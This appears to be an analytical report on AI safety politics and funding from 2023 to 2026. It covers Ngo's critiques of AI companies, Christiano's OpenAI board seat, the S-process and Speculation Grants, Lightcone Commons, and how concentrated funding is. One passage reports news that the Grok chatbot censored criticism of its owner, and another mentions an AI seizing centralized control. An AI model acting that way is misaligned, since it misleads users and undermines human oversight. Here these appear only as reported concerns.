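Ngo (2025) published *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, a talk he had given to an EA audience in Boston the year before. He divided the history of EA and AI safety into three waves. People worked out the ideas in the first and built organizations in the second. In the third, which included FTX's collapse and the launch of ChatGPT, their actions affected the whole world.

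He argued that each wave needs different habits. Chasing a few huge successes made sense in the second wave because a failed startup does little damage, but a movement that shapes national policy can do immense harm. His cautionary example was environmentalism, which he said had caused climate change by blocking nuclear power. He told the audience to take this claim at about 80% strength, and one reader pointed out that oil, gas and coal companies had also contributed. He feared that AI safety could do similar harm, for instance by centralizing control over AI and making it easier for a person or an AI to seize that control.

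Ngo wanted AI regulation to work more like the US Constitution, with checks and balances that could satisfy both people who fear chaos and people who fear concentrated power. He thought an agency that could veto AI systems would not be enough. He also wanted people of good character in sensitive positions, because politics has few clear rules to constrain a bad person. Raemon, a reader, agreed with much of Ngo's talk but said that "be virtuous" isn't guidance anyone can act on, and that a lot depends on which virtues you choose.

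The sharpest dispute was over Ngo's passing remark that Elon Musk wanted to decentralize control of information. One reader called this naive because Musk stood to gain from centralization, and cited news reports that his company's chatbot, Grok, had censored criticism of him. Ngo didn't accept that Musk had clearly ordered the censorship, but he conceded that he should have separated a political platform from what its supporters really want. He wrote that it would be more accurate to say Musk favored decentralization until he could centralize power himself, though he thought this was probably a bit too cynical. On this view, a call for decentralization is most credible from someone who would lose power by it, as MacAskill did when he gave up his board seat.

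### Whether AI companies captured the field

After leaving OpenAI, Ngo criticized AI companies and his own past conduct. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had captured "alignment research," the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment researchers had hoped to advance alignment faster than AI's general abilities. Instead, he wrote, they had helped build the products that set off the AI race.

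His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. Alignment researchers developed it at OpenAI and later used it at DeepMind and Anthropic to build chatbots. OpenAI had also presented WebGPT, a model that could look things up online, as alignment work, arguing that this ability would make the model more honest. A member of the WebGPT team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web."

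Researchers often justified such work by saying that quick progress now would use up the easy improvements and make later progress slower and safer. Ngo objected that people had used this argument for speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, and that if all of these speed up now, nothing is left to slow progress later.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, has disputed how much RLHF mattered. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo pointed to an OpenAI test in which raters preferred a small model trained with RLHF to an imitation-trained model more than 100 times its size. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, noted that the small model had probably learned to please those particular raters. The test therefore doesn't settle how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's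 success. Christiano's defense also doesn't answer Ngo's broader complaint that the same project could count as both safety research and product development, and that hardly anyone inside the companies objected in public.

Ngo blamed this silence on people's fear of offending the powerful, including his own. When he reread an old post about the field's reluctance to criticize AI companies, he found that he had strongly downvoted it, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

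He thought no existing institution was reliable enough to serve as a central judge of who was at fault. He wanted individuals to demand honest public discussion, then decide whom to work for, fund and associate with based on who took part sincerely. Cremer had taken nearly the opposite approach to a similar problem, seeking better procedures so that a movement's safety wouldn't depend on a few people being brave.

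Kulveit's reply to Ngo shows why she might have a point. In early 2023, Kulveit's research group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thinking. The group published none of them and worked on theory instead. It got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Ngo had praised Daniel Kokotajlo for standing up to OpenAI, but Kulveit pointed out that people listened to Kokotajlo because he used to work there. The same was partly true of Ngo, and someone with the foresight never to join would have had a smaller audience.

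Ngo answered that a few leaders who did this well would make it easier for everyone else. He may be right, but those leaders would still need funding, which Kulveit's group had found hard to get.

### Anthropic as an unofficial center

Ngo also argued that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had become the implicit cultural, financial and leadership center of EA. He feared that the rest of the movement would mainly supply Anthropic with recruits. As evidence, he cited Habryka's claim that most EA talent worked there, then corrected himself, saying Habryka had meant talent in EA's AI safety work. Ngo hadn't checked the claim.

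The personal ties are easier to document. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* criticized an interview in which Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it a bit outdated. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, a former co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025. Money could strengthen these ties. Before Anthropic went public, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the co-founders' giving pledges at about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given away in its history.

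In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, Rowe (2026) writes that the mood reminded him of the months before FTX collapsed, when money and attention energized many people in EA but made him uncomfortable. He had drafted a critical post at the time and regretted not publishing it. The comparison is about how a community behaves around a new fortune and doesn't imply that Anthropic is committing fraud.

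*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* explains why even an honest donor could be a problem. If safety groups depend on wealth from Anthropic, they become less able to call for limits on the company, even if it is behaving well and nobody asks them to keep quiet. Breaking up Effective Ventures did not address this kind of influence, because a donor can have it without a board seat.

### Christiano and Constellation

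In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across the company. He is a non-voting observer on the company's own board, according to the foundation's announcement, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining that board too.

In response, Ngo gave up his membership of the Constellation offices, where Christiano's Alignment Research Center and the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research work. Ngo called Christiano the closest thing to a leader of the "pragmatic" wing of AI safety, and the biggest influence on Constellation's strategy. He thought that joining the board would make Christiano less willing to criticize OpenAI, and that OpenAI would use Christiano's reputation to deflect outside criticism.

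Ngo argued partly from experience. He wrote that at OpenAI he had often acted out of fear of displeasing executives. When the board tried to fire chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, several senior safety researchers pushed to bring him back because they were scared of losing their influence. Ngo had also found no comments critical of OpenAI from Christiano's years there. He still called Christiano far more morally serious than OpenAI's executives, and said he would think better of the move if Christiano committed to openness and showed he was willing to be fired for it.

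Christiano (2026) gave his own reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly and wanted to help the committee with oversight. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior they could verify.

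One commenter doubted that Christiano still led anyone, since he seemed to have mostly stopped posting when he joined the US government. The commenter thought it reasonable for some people to give up their public voice to talk sense to powerful institutions while others stay independent. Another commenter thought it was crazy that people had to choose.

Both sides could cite what Christiano did next. He told readers that being a director had softened his statement, which fits Ngo's prediction. Yet one reader found the statement starker than his earlier writing. When readers asked, he also confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which restricted criticism of the company, and said he held no OpenAI shares. He hadn't discussed the agreement publicly before. The reader who had pressed him on it found his explanation reasonable.

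The value of the seat also depends on what the committee can do. Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's risk rules would allow it. The foundation's board can replace the company's directors at any time. But nine people, including Altman, sit on both boards, so if the foundation needed to overrule the company, most of its directors would be overruling a board they also sit on. Christiano and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, are the only members of the foundation's board who don't have a vote on the company's.

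## AI safety funding from 2023 to 2026: who gives and who decides

Two funds that opened in 2023 did some of what MacAskill recommended that year, on a small scale. Austin Chen, who came from the prediction-market site Manifold Markets, founded Manifund, where people publicly post funding proposals for regrantors and other donors to support. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps.

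Manifund and Zhang's fund still give far less than Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's funders that was last updated on November 1, reports that in 2025 Manifund gave about $6 million to 144 projects, Zhang's fund gave about $15 million, and Coefficient gave $409 million.

### Habryka's complaint

In 2024, Good Ventures decided to support fewer areas, which reopened the argument about why AI safety had so few other funders. Habryka put much of the blame on Open Philanthropy. He wrote that he had spent years on projects meant to bring in more funders, and that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund them and discouraged him from pursuing them.

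One of these projects was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Another was Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka's team built so that donors besides Tallinn could use similar methods. Lightspeed organized $9.62 million in grants in late 2023, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Habryka then stopped working on it, in large part because Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for everything Lightcone did except LessWrong. He said Open Philanthropy's staff told him this after six months of delays, without asking what the other work would cost.

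A reader found the complaint odd because Tallinn was a separate donor, so it seemed natural for him to pay for these projects. The reader added that Open Philanthropy's money would have made them more like one of its own regranting programs. Habryka replied that he had asked only for development and running costs, not for money to give away. He agreed that leaving Tallinn to pay wasn't a crazy decision. He said the discouragement had hurt more, and that he mostly picked it up from casual conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them.

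Outsiders can't check what people hinted in private. But Moskovitz didn't dispute the account. He said he also wanted more funders, regretted the lost time, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for it. When FTX appeared, he had felt the field was finally getting more than one big donor.

By October 2025, Open Philanthropy was openly looking for other funders. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a month before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, the staff wrote that they could typically offer outside donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety, partly because Good Ventures was not well placed to support some areas and organizations. The staff had a reason to give a high estimate, since they wanted to advise these donors. Even so, the estimate implies that relying on one main donor had left some of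 the best projects short of money.

### How the S-process works

SFF runs grant rounds using the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"), which combines evaluators' judgments without requiring them to agree. A round goes roughly like this:

1. Each evaluator studies the applications and estimates how much good the first dollar to each project would do, and how quickly the value of further dollars falls.
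2. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their estimates.
3. Each donor makes the same kind of estimate about the evaluators, recording how much to rely on each one and when to start relying more on someone else.
4. Software simulates the evaluators taking turns, each giving the next bit of money to whichever project they value most at that point.
5. The donors look at the results, make final adjustments and decide what to give.

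The Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledged in its *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021) that a project needs one enthusiastic evaluator rather than a majority. For example, the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which the six evaluators in the main group accounted for only $46,000. The other $1,561,000 came from three evaluators in a separate "Freedom Track."

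SFF's process is close to having several independent funders, any of whom can fund a project, so it should fund more unusual projects but also make more mistakes. To partly offset this, SFF added a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's estimates, which directed about a tenth of the $34.33 million in the 2025 round.

The number of evaluators is also a poor measure of how evenly they share control. The three evaluators in the Freedom Track directed $13.99 million, or 41% of the round, although SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million. Tallinn was the only donor that year, and the result depended heavily on how much he chose to rely on each evaluator.

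### Speculation Grants

An S-process round takes months, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives individuals called Speculators their own budgets for projects that can't wait. The program began in 2022 with about 20 people and $4 million, according to the fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By early 2025 there were about 40 Speculators with a combined $20 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) explains the rules with an imaginary Speculator, Alice, who has a budget of $200,000. She approves $50,000 for the "Beta Institute," leaving her $150,000. Beta then enters the next S-process round. If the round recommends $120,000 for Beta, Beta gets another $70,000. If it recommends only $30,000, Beta keeps the $50,000 but gets nothing more.

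The round also resets Alice's budget. The software compares the value of her grant with that of the best dollar anyone gave in the round. Suppose her $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 of those best dollars. Tallinn sets the reward rate for the Speculators as a group. If he chooses three to one, Alice's budget grows by $99,000 to $249,000, though she never receives any of this money herself.

A Speculator can back projects that the evaluators won't like, but her budget will shrink if she keeps doing so. The scheme therefore rewards Speculators for predicting what the evaluators will like. That should discourage careless grants, but over time it also moves money away from Speculators who disagree with the evaluators. The scheme also affects which applications get into a round, because a Speculation Grant is the only guaranteed way in. Evaluators can admit applications without one, but over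 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant.

### New funders in 2026

In July 2026, Habryka returned to his earlier project and announced a platform called Lightcone Commons in a piece of the same name (Habryka, 2026). The platform uses a version of the S-process and is open to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year. Evaluators don't have to look at every application, and applicants don't need a Speculation Grant. Nobody can veto a grant that another donor wants to make, although Lightcone can refuse to handle the payment.

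Donors who like the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, one donor might have $10 million to give and want a project to get $100,000, while another has $5 million and wants it to get $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone. In total, the first donor pays about $67,000 and the second about $83,000.

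Evaluators earn 2% of the money donors give on their advice, so one who directs $5 million earns $100,000. The fee pays them for their time but also gives them a reason to recommend what donors already like.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others gave the same amount, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. By November, Lightcone expected the total to be about $45 million. Lightcone had not published the results and no longer listed how much most donors were giving, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the extra money came from new donors.

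The evaluators are easier to trace. Of the 15 that Lightcone had confirmed by November, at least five, including Habryka, were also on SFF's list of Speculators. (Ngo is another of the 15, though not on that list.)

The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, used to make 100 to 200 small grants a year, worth $5 million to $6 million in total. In 2025 it made 20, worth $1.2 million, and in August 2026, while Lightcone Commons was getting started, it shut down. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. The fund set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The successor's one full-time employee also evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons.

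Many of the people who would once have applied to the Long-Term Future Fund can now apply to BlueDot Impact, a training organization. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million, nearly all of them that year. But BlueDot had received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025, and in September 2026 it took over Coefficient's grants for career changers. A different organization therefore decides who gets funded, but much of the money may still come from Moskovitz and Tuna.

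The clearest example of a new donor is Jan Beckers, a German technology investor who committed €50 million over three to seven years. The Astralis Foundation, another independent source of money, pools gifts from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates, and planned to reach about $100 million in 2026. It usually searches for projects itself, but its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) invited applications for about $10 million of work on how countries other than the US and China could make AI safer.

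The OpenAI Foundation, whose money depends on its large stake in OpenAI, could be a much larger funder than either. In June it said it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience," which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models. By November it had not published a list of those grants or a way to apply for AI safety funding.

### How concentrated the money is

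Manifund estimates what each funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The percentages below follow from those estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million (72%) | $1,000 million (54%) |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million (13%) |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million (11%) | $200 million (11%) |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million (5%) | $100 million (5%) |
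| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million (5%) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million (6%) | $64 million (3%) |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million (2%) |
| Six smaller funders | $32 million (6%) | $93 million (5%) |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1,852 million** |

If the forecasts hold, Coefficient's giving will more than double, but its share will fall from 72% to 54% because other funders' combined giving will rise from $157 million to $852 million.

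The 54% is uncertain, though, because Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, so the AI portion must be smaller. By mid-October, its public lists showed about $287 million for 2026 but left out at least $240 million in grants it had announced elsewhere. If its AI giving stopped at the combined $527 million and the other forecasts held, its share would be 38%.

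The other forecasts could also be too high. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess based on incomplete announcements, and Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. If the foundation gave nothing in 2026 and Longview only matched its 2025 total, Coefficient's share would be 68%, only slightly lower than in 2025.

The table also counts some money twice, such as funds that Coefficient grants to BlueDot and BlueDot then gives to others, though Manifund doesn't think this changes the overall picture much. The table leaves out some smaller funders, including the Future of Life Institute, which listed about $7 million in grants for 2025.

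Much less than the total is available to researchers without contacts at the large funders. Only six funders in the table take general applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Beckers's fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. Coefficient also takes applications for certain kinds of work, but it finds most of its grants itself.

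### A second allocator, but the same donor

SFF looks like an alternative to Coefficient, and in some ways it is one. But of the $63.13 million that it recommended in its 2026 main round, Moskovitz supplied $29.03 million and Tallinn $34.10 million. Nearly half of the money therefore came from Coefficient's main donor. (Manifund calls this SFF's first round with more than one donor, but a 2021 round had three.)

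Counting Moskovitz's $29 million under Coefficient would raise Coefficient's share of the 2026 total only from 54% to about 56%. His role matters more to the groups SFF supports, because a fall in his wealth or a change in his views could affect both of their most likely funders.

Moskovitz let people outside Coefficient help choose where $29 million went. In 2023 he had told reformers that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, would want to support a new method if its grants looked good. SFF's evaluators aren't elected, but they can back a project that Coefficient has rejected, as long as the donors agree.

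Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, wrote that evaluators like him were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the 2026 round but faced more than 200 applications even after the first filter. He thought the process was "clearly breaking down," though he still viewed it favorably overall and said the projects were better than before.

Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that administers the S-process, wrote in September that the round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company had not gone ahead with some applications that evaluators had recommended. It said it didn't want to recommend work that would predictably inflame public debate about AI, or to deal with people who spread calls for violence.

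The company also asked nine outside organizations for non-binding advice on 30 to 35 disputed grants. In early messages, it wrongly said this panel could approve or veto the grants. It has named four of the nine, and at least three of them, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, were on SFF's list of grants for 2025, so past grantees were advising on other applicants' grants.

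The donors could still decline to fund a grant after SFF announced its recommendations. On October 3, three days after the announcement, SFF withdrew its support for the alignment researcher John Wentworth because of public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF." Tallinn and Moskovitz would not pay the rest of the grant, though SFF had already paid out a Speculation Grant.

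Donors on Lightcone Commons have two months to pay once they lock in their grants, and Habryka says he will ban anyone who doesn't. The ban can't force them to pay, but it gives grantees more protection than a recommendation that donors can drop without penalty.

### What several funders meant for FAR.AI

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and runs workshops, named five main sources for its 2025 funding commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026): Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum supports. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, and expected its mix of funders to help it stay independent and survive changes in funding.

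FAR.AI didn't say how much each funder gave, but some of the amounts must have been fairly small. SFF recommended $919,000, about 3% of the total, and $719,000 of that was a matching pledge that FAR.AI could collect only by raising money from others. Schmidt Sciences divided about $10 million among 27 projects in 2025. The AI Safety Fund started with a little over $10 million for all its grantees, and by late 2026 it appeared to be winding down.

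Coefficient was therefore probably by far the largest of the five. If it withdrew, the others could help FAR.AI through a few difficult months, because they already know its work, but they probably couldn't pay for a staff of 30.

### Anthropic's new donors

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They can do so without losing their majority vote on most company matters.

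Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimated that the next wave of funding would reach $40 billion a year and depend on two stock listings. That is more than 20 times what Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026. A single year of such funding would also exceed Transformer's pre-listing estimate of the co-founders' total pledges. The $40 billion figure is very uncertain because the donors haven't said how quickly they will give or how much will go to AI safety.

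These donors could make different choices from Moskovitz and from each other, but their fortunes depend on the same company, and some of their grantees may need to criticize its safety practices. Coefficient has tried to limit a similar conflict of interest. In October 2026 it said it and Good Ventures would by default donate their stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they would have no financial interest in the companies their AI policy grants might affect.

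The donors would also lose money together if AI companies lost value. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the listing but were about 45% above it by December 4, according to Fortune. Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely it was that Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies would lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted gave him an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude, but would have guessed higher.

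Chen also suspected that much of Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth depends on AI. If he is right, Coefficient, SFF and the OpenAI Foundation, which account for about 71% of expected 2026 giving, would be exposed to the same crash even before any Anthropic money arrives.

Another person Chen consulted suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding could be worth far less if AI had stalled. That reasoning applies if the crash comes from a real slowdown in the technology. But share prices can also collapse while research continues, and safety groups would then have to lay people off while their work was still urgent.
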